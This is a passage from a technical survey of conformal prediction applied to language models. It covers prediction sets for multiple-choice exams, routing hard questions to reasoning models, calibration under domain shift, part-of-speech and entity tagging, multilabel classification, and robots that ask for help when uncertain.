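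A one-letter set can be right less often than the 90% target. For InternLM-7B on MMLU, with the simple score, the top answer was correct for 80% of the questions with one-letter sets, 60% of those with two letters and 13% of those with all six. Longer sets contained the correct answer more often, which kept overall coverage close to 90%. Kumar and colleagues found coverage near 90% at every set size for most subjects, so the gap depends on the model and the data.

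### Stronger models and hidden probabilities

Ye and colleagues could not obtain exact letter probabilities from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they estimated them by sampling 50 answers to each MMLU question and counting the letters. GPT-4 answered 81.8% of the questions correctly, and its prediction sets averaged 1.65 options. GPT-3.5 answered 63.0% correctly, and its sets averaged 3.05 options. They checked the sampling method on Qwen-72B, where the sets averaged 2.43 options with sampling and 2.33 with the true probabilities.

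Sampling has since become its own line of research. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) measures certainty by the agreement among repeated answers. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that a finite number of samples may miss some candidates, and bases its score on the model's internal representations instead. Some companies do reveal the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses these to apply the procedure of Ye and colleagues to GPT models on clinical questions. Contrary to their expectations, Ashby and colleagues found that methods without access to logits had, on average, smaller coverage errors and smaller sets than methods with access. Their comparison pools different tasks and models, and the difference was greatest for open-ended answers, so it provides little evidence about multiple-choice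 exams.

Small models still need large prediction sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, needs an average of about 2.6 of the four letters to reach 95% coverage on MMLU. Methods with similar averages can behave very differently. Adaptive prediction sets with a penalty for unlikely labels, a common method, averaged 2.60 letters and returned a single letter for 22% of questions. A method designed only to produce single letters averaged 2.63 but returned one letter for 46% of questions, so it must have returned all four for nearly all the others. Which method is better depends on whether users can make use of a set of three letters.

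*Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) reports prediction sets more than three times as large on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Part of the increase must come from the format, because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. The paper suggests that tolerating an error rate of about 40%, rather than the usual 10%, gives the best balance between errors and set size.

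The leading models of 2026 answer more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly, so a 90% coverage target is too low to be informative for them. Most of the multiple-choice studies that Ashby and colleagues list used much smaller open models.

### Sending hard questions to a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, which improves accuracy on hard questions but uses many tokens. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of a prediction set to decide which questions to send to a reasoning model. An ordinary LLM first computes the set from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. If the set holds one letter, that letter is the answer. Otherwise the question goes to the reasoning model.

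The error rate α determines how many questions go where. Su and colleagues try a range of values and keep the one that maximises

3 · H(set sizes) + H(one letter or not)

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. The first term is high when the set sizes vary widely between questions, and the second when about half the sets hold a single letter. The results for Qwen-2.5-14B, paired with a reasoning model of the same size, were:

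| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | CP-Router | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 46.9% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 22.8% |
| High-school maths | 31.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 7.3% |
| College maths | 36.2% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 44.9% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 25.2% | 44.0% | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| Science and technology (STEM-MCQA) | 30.4% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 7.5% |
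| Chemistry in Chinese | 82.1% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 68.0% |

The savings, measured against sending every question to the reasoning model, are modest except in chemistry, where the ordinary model did better than the reasoning model. With two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the router saved 6–14% on the first six benchmarks and 19% in chemistry. The router can send fewer questions to the reasoning model when the ordinary model is stronger. With DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it sent only 54.7% of the GPQA questions to R1 and was more accurate than either model alone.

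With the simple score, a set holds one letter exactly when the top probability reaches the threshold 1 − q̂ and the second does not, so CP-Router is close to a plain threshold on the top probability. Su and colleagues also tested plain thresholds. On elementary maths, a threshold of 0.7 gave 92.1% accuracy and saved 20.8% of the tokens, nearly the same as CP-Router, but on high-school maths it saved only 1.9%. CP-Router's advantage is that it adapts the threshold to each benchmark, which is due to the entropy formula rather than to conformal prediction itself. Because that formula uses the set sizes on the test questions to choose α, the coverage theorem no longer strictly applies. Even when it does apply, the theorem does not guarantee the accuracy of the final answers.

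*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the prediction sets to remove answer options. If the set is {C, D}, the program rewrites the question with only those two options and asks the same model again. At 95% coverage, pruning removes the correct option from at most 5% of questions on average, so accuracy rises if having fewer options helps the model on more than 5% of questions.

### When the test questions differ from the calibration questions

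All these results come from calibrating and testing on questions from the same source. Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another. With a cut-off from high-school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83%. Between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, it stayed closer to 90%. The 83% is weak evidence because it comes from one of 240 pairs, and the smallest subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance could shift coverage by several points. But a drop makes sense, because a cut-off from an easier subject is too strict for a harder one.

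Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to repair coverage when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input doesn't. This assumption suits exams, since a question has the same answer whichever exam it appears in. Each calibration example gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x among test inputs) / (frequency of x among calibration inputs)

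and its score then counts for a share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

of the total, where x is the new question. The new question's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinitely high score, because its true score is unknown. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. If all weights are 1, every share is 1/(n+1), and this is the ordinary rule.

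Suppose history and maths are equally common in the source of the calibration questions, but 80% of the test questions are maths. Maths questions get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and history questions 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The calibration set has 10 history and 9 maths questions, and α is 0.2. The four highest scores, all from maths, are 0.75, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95. The ordinary cut-off is the 16th smallest of the 19 scores, 0.75, so an answer letter needs a probability of at least 0.25 to enter the prediction set.

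For a new maths question, the weights add up to 10 × 0.4 + 9 × 1.6 + 1.6 = 20. Each maths question has a share of 0.08, and so does the infinite score. The shares above the cut-off may total at most 0.2, which allows for the infinite score and one maths score. The cut-off rises to 0.90, so a letter now needs a probability of only 0.10. For a new history question, the sum is 18.8 and the cut-off is 0.82.

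Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw², its effective size here is about 14 instead of 19. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% without a shift, 82.2% with one, and 90.8% after weighting, though weighted coverage varied more from trial to trial. They used the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift themselves. The theorem also requires that every kind of test input can occur in the calibration data, so weighting cannot calibrate for maths questions using history questions alone. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates this condition.

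In practice the weights are unknown. A developer who has unlabelled test questions can train a classifier to distinguish them from the calibration questions, and compute the weights from its probabilities. But if the two sets cover different subjects, such as law and physics, the classifier can separate them so easily that the calibration questions get weights near zero and the new question gets a very large one. Nearly all the total weight is then on the infinite score, so every prediction set contains all the answer letters.

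*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to prevent this. Its method, DS-CP, first turns each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and trains the classifier on those. It then replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. In the example, that is 1.6, so the cut-off is 0.90 for every new question. With these changes, the exact guarantee no longer holds. Coverage can fall below 1 − α by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two domains, which nobody can measure without labelled test questions.

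Lin and colleagues used the MMLU data of Ye and colleagues, divided into 17 subjects, and tested all 272 ordered pairs of subjects with 16 models. With standard calibration, coverage was well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on the median pair for several models. DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model, with modestly larger sets. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it was already sufficient. The study compares DS-CP only with standard calibration at the same target. Standard calibration at a higher target, such as 93%, would also have raised every median, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from larger sets alone. Other researchers have applied similarity weights to the choice of the next token.

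### Answers that nobody offered

The guarantee applies to the letter of the correct option, so it depends on one of the options being right. Examiners make sure of this, but outside exams someone has to write the options and may not include the right answer. If the options include a right answer for only 80% of users' questions, prediction sets that cover 90% of those questions contain a right answer for just 72% of all questions, however well the developer has calibrated the model on exams. An option such as "None of the above" helps only if it is sometimes correct in the calibration data, but it is never correct in the data of Ye and colleagues.

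Often the model writes the options. In robot planning, it lists possible next actions. Su and colleagues used the same approach for GSM8K, a set of maths problems without options. Llama-3-8B proposed its four most likely answers, and the program added "Others" as a fifth. The router, which decides which questions need long reasoning, avoided it on 32.9% of them and reached 77.9% accuracy, 1.1 points below the reasoning model.

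Recasting a task as multiple choice can also change what it measures. In the summary task of Ye and colleagues, two of the four summaries offered belong to other articles. Recognising the right summary is much easier than writing one, so a small prediction set does not mean that the model can summarise. The letter probabilities taken straight after a question reflect the model's answer before any reasoning. If the model reasons first, its reasoning has usually determined the answer before it reaches the letter, and one letter gets nearly all the probability.

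Ye and colleagues also tried the method on trivia questions without answer options. They sampled 20 free-text answers per question and calibrated a cut-off for them. Coverage for the seven models ranged from 76.5% to 88.9%, below the 90% target, because for some questions none of the 20 answers was right.

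## Tagging words and assigning several labels

Many language tasks need several answers at once, unlike reviews and exam questions, which need one each. A tagger labels every word in a sentence, and a news archive may file one article under three subjects. Conformal prediction works here too, but the user first has to decide whether the guarantee should cover each label on its own, all the labels together, or a certain share of them.

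### Part-of-speech tags

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word a grammatical category, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. It is an easy task by the field's standards. Many words have only one possible tag, and a program that gives every word its most common tag labels about 92% of words correctly.

*Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (Dey, Ding and colleagues, 2021) added split conformal prediction to two neural taggers. One used BERT, and the other was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads each sentence forwards and backwards. Both were tested on the Brown Corpus, which has 500 documents, more than 57,000 hand-tagged sentences and, after cleaning, 190 tags. Dey and colleagues trained on 80% of the sentences, calibrated on 10% and tested on 10%, and averaged the results over five random splits. The nonconformity score was one minus the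 probability of the tag.

| Coverage target | BERT: sets with several tags | BERT: tags per set | BiLSTM: sets with several tags | BiLSTM: tags per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0% | 0.96 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 99% | 3.3% | 1.04 | 15.7% | 1.27 |
| 99.9% | 35.8% | 2.63 | 54.2% | 3.43 |

Coverage was within 0.05 percentage points of the target in all six cases. At the 99% target, someone checking BERT's output would have to choose between tags for only one word in 30. At the 99.9% target, they would have to choose for more than one word in three, from five or six tags on average.

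The 95% target is lower than BERT's accuracy of 97.9%, so the doubtful words get empty sets, as with two-label classifiers. About 4.3% of the sets were empty and 0.7% contained a single wrong tag. BERT's most probable tag was wrong for 2.1% of words, so about two thirds of its mistakes fell on words with empty sets. An empty set is therefore a fairly good warning sign here, although BERT's most probable tag was right for about two thirds of the words with empty sets.

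Dey and colleagues split the corpus by sentence rather than by document, so the measured coverage may not hold for new documents, as with utterances from one conversation. They suggest applying the method to historical texts, because even experts disagree about the tags of some words in dead languages. But such texts would need their own calibration set, and the experts would have to agree on its tags.

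### Missing words

Dey and colleagues also used conformal prediction to fill in missing words. They hid one random word in each sentence and had BERT assign a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. They calibrated on about 1,300 sentences and tested on 1,000.

| Coverage target | Measured coverage | Candidates per set |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73.9% | 3.7 |
| 80% | 79.4% | 7.0 |
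| 90% | 89.8% | 43.6 |
| 95% | 94.8% | 176.8 |

At the 95% coverage target, a prediction set for a tag contains at most one tag, while a set for a missing word contains 177 candidates on average. This is partly because there are more words than tags to choose from, and partly because the rest of a sentence usually determines a missing word's grammatical category but seldom the word itself. BERT's first choice of word was right only 54% of the time.

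In one of their examples, transcription software had failed to recognise the word after "to go with him to a community" in a talk. At the 75% target, the prediction set was {college, center, event, conference, meeting, dinner, gathering}. The speaker had said "meeting", but "event" or "gathering" would hardly have changed the sense. In the 2022 journal version, Dey and colleagues note that many of BERT's errors are probably synonyms of the right word. Calibration counts a synonym as a miss, which raises the cut-off and enlarges every set.

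In another sentence, the software had missed two neighbouring words, "followed them", and neither set contained the right word. When Dey and colleagues restored one word and hid only the other, both sets contained the right word. This is a single example, but the failure is unsurprising because every calibration sentence had exactly one hidden word, and a sentence with two is not exchangeable with them.

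### Every word, or the whole sentence

The 99% guarantee for tags is an average over words. If errors are independent, the probability that all the sets in a 20-word sentence contain the right tag is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about one such sentence in five has at least one set without the right tag. Real errors are not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult sentences, up to 99% of sentences could be free of them, and if they never occur together, only 80% would be. The same arithmetic explains why ordinary taggers do poorly on whole sentences. Dey and colleagues cite an estimate that taggers with about 97% accuracy per word get only 55–57% of sentences entirely right, and 0.97²⁰ is 54%.

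This matters when another program uses the tags, since a single wrong tag can ruin the analysis of a sentence's grammar. The simplest remedy is to divide the tolerated error rate by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction). Covering 95% of 20-word sentences then requires an error rate of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per word, or 99.75% coverage. The correction works however the errors depend on one another, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary when errors cluster.

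A better method calibrates on whole sentences:

1. For each calibration sentence, compute the score of every word's true tag and keep only the largest.
2. Compute the cut-off from these largest scores in the usual way, with n as the number of sentences.
3. For a new sentence, give each word all the tags that score at or below the cut-off.

All the prediction sets in a sentence contain the right tag exactly when the largest score among the true tags is within the cut-off. The usual rank argument therefore applies with each sentence as one example, so dependence between the words doesn't matter. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses the same idea for chains of programs, such as one that finds names in a text, one that matches each name to a database entry and one that assigns it a type. Using the largest score over the stages gives joint coverage of at least 1 − α and at most about 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

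The coverage guarantee is an average over sentences of all lengths. A long sentence has more chances to contain a badly fitting tag, so coverage tends to be too low for long sentences and too high for short ones.

### Sets of whole label sequences

Building a separate set for each word also fails to account for which labels can occur together. In named-entity recognition, for example, the task is to find names in a text and classify them as people, places or organisations. The usual labelling scheme marks the first word of a name with B, later words of the same name with I, and all other words with O. In "Sarah is from New York City", the correct labels are B-person, O, O, B-place, I-place, I-place. But the set for "New" may include O while the set for "York" includes I-place, and choosing those two labels would continue a name that had not begun.

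Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, build prediction sets of complete label sequences. With four entity types there are nine labels per word, which gives about 10¹⁹ sequences for a 20-word sentence. To avoid listing them all, their program uses a model that scores each label together with its neighbours, and keeps only the 100 best partial sequences at each word. It then rescales the probabilities of the final 100 so that they add up to one, and calibration works as for any classifier. If 100 sequences are not enough, the program returns every possible sequence, which limits useful coverage targets to about 99%.

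In their example, the most probable sequence misses Sarah and has a probability of 0.48, while the correct one has a probability of 0.28. The set contains both because one minus the probability is below the cut-off of 0.75 for each. Both sequences label "New York City" as a place and differ only on Sarah, so a user can see where the model's uncertainty lies.

Singer and colleagues tested this at a 95% target on Wikipedia sentences in nine languages. With one minus the probability as the score, coverage was 96.8% and the sets averaged 1.8 sequences. With the cumulative score of adaptive prediction sets, coverage was again far above the target, at 99.5%, and the sets averaged 45 sequences. Adding a penalty for low-ranked sequences reduced the average to 2.2 sequences and coverage to 95.0%.

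As expected, coverage depended on sentence length. Separate cut-offs for different lengths corrected this:

| Sentence length | Coverage, one cut-off | Sequences per set | Coverage, separate cut-offs | Sequences per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 words | 98.4% | 1.8 | 96.5% | 1.3 |
| 21–30 words | 96.6% | 1.8 | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| Over 40 words | 93.3% | 1.8 | 95.8% | 6.1 |

With one cut-off, the sets were equally large at every length, which suggests that the model's probabilities don't reflect how much harder long sentences are. Coverage also differed between languages, from 92.3% in Russian to 99.2% in Spanish. Using a separate cut-off for each language raised coverage in Russian to 96.1%, but the average set grew from 1.9 to 6.7 sequences. In Spanish, the average set shrank to 1.2.

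Unlike length and language, the number of names in a sentence is unknown before the model labels it. Coverage was 97.3% for sentences with one name and 90.2% for those with four. Singer and colleagues therefore also calibrate each entity type separately and keep a sequence only if every name in it passes. For a sentence in which the model finds s names, they raise the coverage required for each name to 0.95^(1/s), which is 98.3% for three names. This kept coverage above 95% for one to five names, but the sets grew to 8 to 29 sequences, up from about 1.5 to 2. The formula assumes that errors on different names are independent, and the model's count of names may be wrong.

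Set size also depends on how well the model matches the data. On English news articles from 1996 and 1997, four public models needed between 5 and 25 sequences on average to reach about 95% coverage. When Singer and colleagues merged all the entity types into one, the same models needed only 2 to 4. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about what kind of thing a name refers to rather than where the names are.

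If a user only needs the individual names, a set of possible types for each name is more compact. For the same news articles, these sets averaged 1.2 to 2.0 types with about 98% coverage. Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) applied such sets to shop receipts, from which a program extracts details for business records. At a 98% target, coverage was 98.3%, and 70% of the sets held a single label, so a person might have to check the other 30%.

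LLMs can extract names and other details without tagging each word. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 on 1,000 American drug labels. The model was right for 97.7% of about 110,000 extracted items, so only an accuracy target above 97.7% would be informative, since accepting every item would already meet a lower one.

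### Sets that people can read

A set of 25 label sequences that differ in one or two places is tedious to read. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) describes sets in fewer terms when the possible answers have some structure. If the answer is a year, the set is a few intervals. For emotions in a comment, the set can name a broad group instead of listing each emotion in it.

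The user chooses m, the largest number of intervals or groups allowed. For a threshold τ, the program then solves

minimise the number of answers covered, subject to total probability ≥ τ and at most m intervals or groups

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B questions whose answers were years between 1970 and 2020. One question asked when a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the right answer was 1979. An ordinary prediction set contained six years: 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. At a 90% target with m = 4, the structured set was 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019, which covers eight years. With m = 1 it was 1979–2019, which is easy to read but covers 41 years. The model's first answers were right only about a third of the time, so both kinds of set had to be large.

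Calibration is harder than usual because the sets are not nested. A higher τ can replace two short intervals with a different, longer one, and the right answer may drop out. Zhang and colleagues therefore test thresholds in order, from the most cautious downwards, and stop at the first failure, as in Learn-then-Test. A threshold passes if the calibration set has at most ℓ misses, where ℓ is the largest number for which

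P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ ℓ) < δ

With 100 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most 3 misses are allowed, although 10 would match the tolerated rate of 10%. This stricter limit ensures that at least 99% of calibration sets yield a threshold with at least 90% coverage.

They also offer a less strict test that aims only at average coverage and permits up to (n+1)α misses, one more than the ordinary conformal rule. With 19 calibration examples and nested sets, the extra miss could lower coverage from 90% to 85%, but with 1,000 examples the difference is negligible.

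### Several labels for one text

In multilabel classification, a text can have any number of labels, including none. Several methods apply conformal prediction to this task, and their guarantees differ.

Suppose a model gives a news article probabilities of 0.9 for politics, 0.6 for health and 0.1 for sport. Its correct labels are politics and health. The calibration set has 19 articles, and α is 0.1.

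**Every combination as a class.** Three labels have 2³ = 8 combinations, including the empty one. A simple way to estimate a combination's probability is to multiply the probabilities of its parts. For politics and health without sport, this gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486. Politics alone gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324, and no other combination gets more than 0.054. If the 18th smallest calibration score is 0.70, a combination needs a probability of at least 0.30, so the prediction set contains {politics, health} and {politics}. The set is guaranteed to contain the exact correct combination at least 90% of the time, even if the labels depend on one another and the multiplied probabilities are therefore wrong.

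*A Cross-Conformal Predictor for Multi-label Classification*, by Harris Papadopoulos, is an early example of this approach. In *A Deep Neural Network Conformal Predictor for Multi-label Text Classification*, Paisios, Lenc and colleagues (2019) applied it to Reuters news reports, using the 20 most frequent subjects as labels. They report error rates close to the chosen ones and sets small enough for practical use. Twenty labels have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but they mention only tens of thousands, so they probably left out combinations with many labels. For instance, allowing at most five labels per article leaves 21,700.

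Each further label doubles the number of combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impossible. In *Well-calibrated Confidence Measures for Multi-label Text Classification*, Maltoudoglou, Paisios and colleagues (2023) remove combinations that are certain to have p-values below α, without computing those p-values. With multiplied probabilities, for example, a product is never larger than any of its factors, so every combination that includes sport has a probability of at most 0.1. That is below 0.30, so all four such combinations can be removed together. The four without politics can be removed for the same reason. Only health is still undecided, which leaves two combinations to check. If 17 of 20 labels have probabilities close enough to 0 or 1, the program has to check only 2³ = 8 combinations instead of about a million.

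The coverage guarantee is unaffected because the removed combinations could never have entered the set. Maltoudoglou and colleagues used the method on the full Reuters collection, Czech documents and academic papers, with more than 10¹⁶ possible combinations, and report that the sets could still be small enough to be useful. The saving in computation depends on the model making confident predictions for most labels. *Scaling Multi-Label Conformal Prediction with Label Interactions* addresses the same problem for methods that account for how labels occur together.

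One can also treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question with its own cut-off, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than that cut-off. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.30 for politics, 0.65 for health and 0.20 for sport. For politics, "yes" scores 0.1 and "no" scores 0.9, so only "yes" stays. For health, "yes" scores 0.4 and "no" scores 0.6, so both stay. For sport, only "no" stays. The output shows which label is in doubt (here, health), and the computation grows in proportion to the number of labels. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* uses this method for toxic comments.

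The guarantee is 90% for each label. With three labels, all three answers are right at least 70% of the time, or 73% if errors are independent. With 20 labels and independent errors, only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of articles would have no errors. A Bonferroni correction can guarantee 90% for the whole article by reducing α to 0.005 per label, which requires at least 199 calibration articles.

Rare labels again need class-conditional calibration, which here means separate cut-offs for "yes" and "no". Without it, if only 5% of articles are about sport, the program could meet the 90% target for that label by always answering "no".

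**A limit on missed labels.** Conformal risk control returns a single list of labels and bounds the average share of true labels that it misses. With 19 articles and α = 0.1, the formula requires

(sum of the 19 missed shares + 1) / 20 ≤ 0.1

so the missed shares may add up to at most 1. Suppose that with a probability threshold of 0.5, two calibration articles each lose one of their two labels, and that any higher threshold loses more. The sum is then exactly 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the new article gets the labels politics and health.

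| Construction | Output for the article | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination as a class | {politics, health} or {politics} | The exact combination is on the list at least 90% of the time |
| Each label separately | Politics: yes; health: yes or no; sport: no | For each label, the right answer is included at least 90% of the time |
| Limit on missed labels | Politics, health | On average, at most 10% of an article's true labels are missing |

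The limit on missed labels is the guarantee that allows incomplete answers most often. If every article had two labels, a 10% limit would allow one label to be missed in one article out of five. A user who wants all the true labels 90% of the time can set the loss to 1 whenever any of them is missing. This amounts to calibrating on the worst-fitting true label of each article, just as whole-sentence coverage uses the worst-fitting tag.

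A text with no labels has zero loss because there are no labels to miss. If 95% of texts have no labels, a program that always returns an empty list has an average loss of at most 0.05, which meets a limit of 0.1. Calibrating only on texts with at least one label avoids this problem, and the guarantee then applies to such texts.

Of the three methods, controlling the risk of missed labels seems the most practical when there are many labels and a person reads the result, because a single list is easy to use and one missing label doesn't count as total failure. Listing combinations of labels makes more sense when a later step needs an exact answer. Calibrating each label separately suits cases where each label triggers its own action.

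### Limiting wrong labels

A method that limits how many correct labels it misses can still return many wrong ones. If the model is poor, the program can meet that limit only by returning long lists. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022), Adam Fisch, Tal Schuster, Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay instead let the user choose how many wrong answers are tolerable, and their method finds as many right ones as it can within that limit.

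In its simplest form, the calculation resembles conformal risk control in reverse. The number of wrong labels never falls as the list grows, so one picks the most generous threshold that still meets the limit. Suppose the user accepts an average of 0.5 wrong labels per article. With three labels an article can have at most three wrong ones, so the condition is

(total number of wrong labels in the 19 calibration articles + 3) / 20 ≤ 0.5

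and the total may be at most 7. The guarantee no longer covers the true labels. On a hard text, the list may be short and miss most of them.

Fisch and colleagues tested the approach on entity recognition, among other tasks. Each candidate is a stretch of words with an entity type. If a sentence contains no names, every candidate is wrong, so guaranteeing coverage makes little sense, but limiting wrong answers is still useful. Singer and colleagues object that the method judges each stretch of words on its own, and that combining the results to label the whole sentence would require conservative corrections and produce very large sets. This is a good reason to prefer label sequences when a later program needs a complete labelling, but it matters less to someone who wants a short list of probable names to check.

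### One acceptable answer

Earlier work by Fisch and colleagues on question answering and fact checking relaxed the goal in another way. As Dey and colleagues describe it, they counted other admissible answers as correct, so the set only has to contain at least one acceptable answer. For example, a fact checker may need just one document that settles a claim, even if any of a dozen would settle it.

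When a set needs to contain only one acceptable answer, calibration uses the smallest score among the acceptable answers to each example. Whole-sentence coverage uses the largest score because every word has to be right. For example, if annotators accept "meeting", "event" and "gathering" as the missing word after "community", the example's score is that of the word to which the model gives the highest probability. This lowers the scores and therefore the cut-off, so the sets become smaller at the same coverage target.

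The list of acceptable answers does not have to be complete. If annotators overlook "get-together", the sets may be larger than necessary, but they still contain an acceptable answer at least as often as guaranteed. Accepting wrong answers during calibration is more harmful, because the program then counts some failures as successes. The sets usually also contain unacceptable answers, so a person or another program still has to pick a good one.

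## Plans written by language models for robots

The person who gave a household robot its instruction is usually nearby and can choose from a set of answers. The robot can act when its prediction set contains one action and ask that person when the set contains several. Its help rate is the share of decisions on which it asks. Researchers have mostly tried to lower this rate while keeping the guarantee.

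### From an instruction to a question

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, the first use of conformal prediction for planning with language models. It turns each decision into a multiple-choice question:

1. A program describes in words what the robot sees and what the user said. An LLM then proposes four different next actions.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
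3. The LLM assigns a probability to each option's letter, as with exam questions.
4. The prediction set contains every option whose probability reaches the calibrated threshold.
5. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to the user, who picks the right action, or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain it. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the user says what to do.

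Ren and colleagues calibrated each of their tests on 400 scenarios in which they knew what the user wanted. For a coverage target of 85%, the ordinary conformal rule would set the cut-off at the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. They wanted at least 99% of possible calibration sets to give at least 85% coverage, which requires a higher cut-off, at about the 357th smallest score, and raises average coverage to about 89%.

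Suppose that score is 0.80, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.20. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the user says "Put the bowl in the microwave". The LLM's probabilities are:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl on the stove | 0.06 |
| D. Pick up the apple | 0.04 |
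| E. An option not listed here | 0.12 |

The prediction set is {A, B}, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If B had received only 0.15, the robot would have used the plastic bowl without asking.

The fifth option, unlike "None of the above" in the exam data of Ye and colleagues, is correct whenever all four proposals are wrong. The calibration therefore accounts for bad proposals.

Using letters also avoids a bias against long sentences. An LLM tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, even if both describe sensible actions. Ren and colleagues also calibrated on sentence probabilities instead of letter probabilities. For instructions with vague numbers, where the options varied most in length, the average set grew from 2.2 to 4.1 options, and the robot asked every time instead of 79% of the time.

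### Plans of several steps

KnowNo scores a task with several steps by its least certain step, just as a tagger calibrated on whole sentences scores each sentence by its worst-fitting tag. If the LLM gives the right actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70, the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo sets the cut-off from these scores, one per task, and the robot applies it at every step.

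A robot's actions change what it sees next, whereas a tagger's output doesn't change the words of the sentence. This adds a difficulty for robots, because the calibration sequences show only what the robot sees if all its earlier actions were right.

The proof deals with this by considering each task only up to the first prediction set that omits the right action. Until then, the robot takes the right action, alone or with the user's help, and stays on the correct sequence. After that, the robot may end up in a situation unlike the calibration data, but the task already counts as a failure, so later errors can't raise the failure rate.

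Sometimes several actions are acceptable, as when the robot may pick up three blocks in any order. Calibration then follows the acceptable action with the highest probability at each step. The guarantee holds only if the user chooses that action too, because any other acceptable action takes the robot off the calibrated sequence. The robot therefore lists the options from most to least probable, and the user should choose the first acceptable one.

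### What the guarantee covers

For tasks from the same source as the calibration tasks, the robot and the user together arrive at the right plan at least as often as the target requires, provided that the scene description is accurate and the user answers correctly. The guarantee does not cover whether the robot can physically carry out the plan. In KnowNo's kitchen test, about 86% of the physical actions succeeded, so the robot completed only 76% of tasks even though the plan was right for 87%.

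The guarantee does not make the actions safe. An action counts as right if the people who labelled the calibration tasks marked it as right, and the other options in a prediction set can be dangerous. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on instructions chosen for their safety risks, such as heating food when some of the containers don't belong in a microwave. With an 85% target, 64% of the prediction sets included a potentially unsafe option, which the user would then have to notice.

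A prediction set can contain only one option even when the instruction is ambiguous. In one of KnowNo's tests, the user asked the robot to put a soda "in the drawer" when there were two drawers. The set contained only the top drawer, which happened to be the one the user meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the LLM towards top drawers.

### Tests on real robots

The main baseline, Simple Set, uses no calibration. It adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. Another baseline, No Help, always carries out the most probable option. In one test a robot arm sorted toy food according to a user's partly stated preferences, and in the other a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. Both tests used PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023.

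| Test and method | Right plans | Completed tasks | Options per set | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (75% target) | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (85% target) | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

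Ren and colleagues set Simple Set's level to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo in simulation. At equal success, KnowNo's help rate was therefore 14 percentage points lower in both tests. The robot using KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks, which is a high rate given that it completed three quarters of them.

The kitchen scenarios were also run with GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%. The guarantee holds for a weaker model because the robot asks for help more often.

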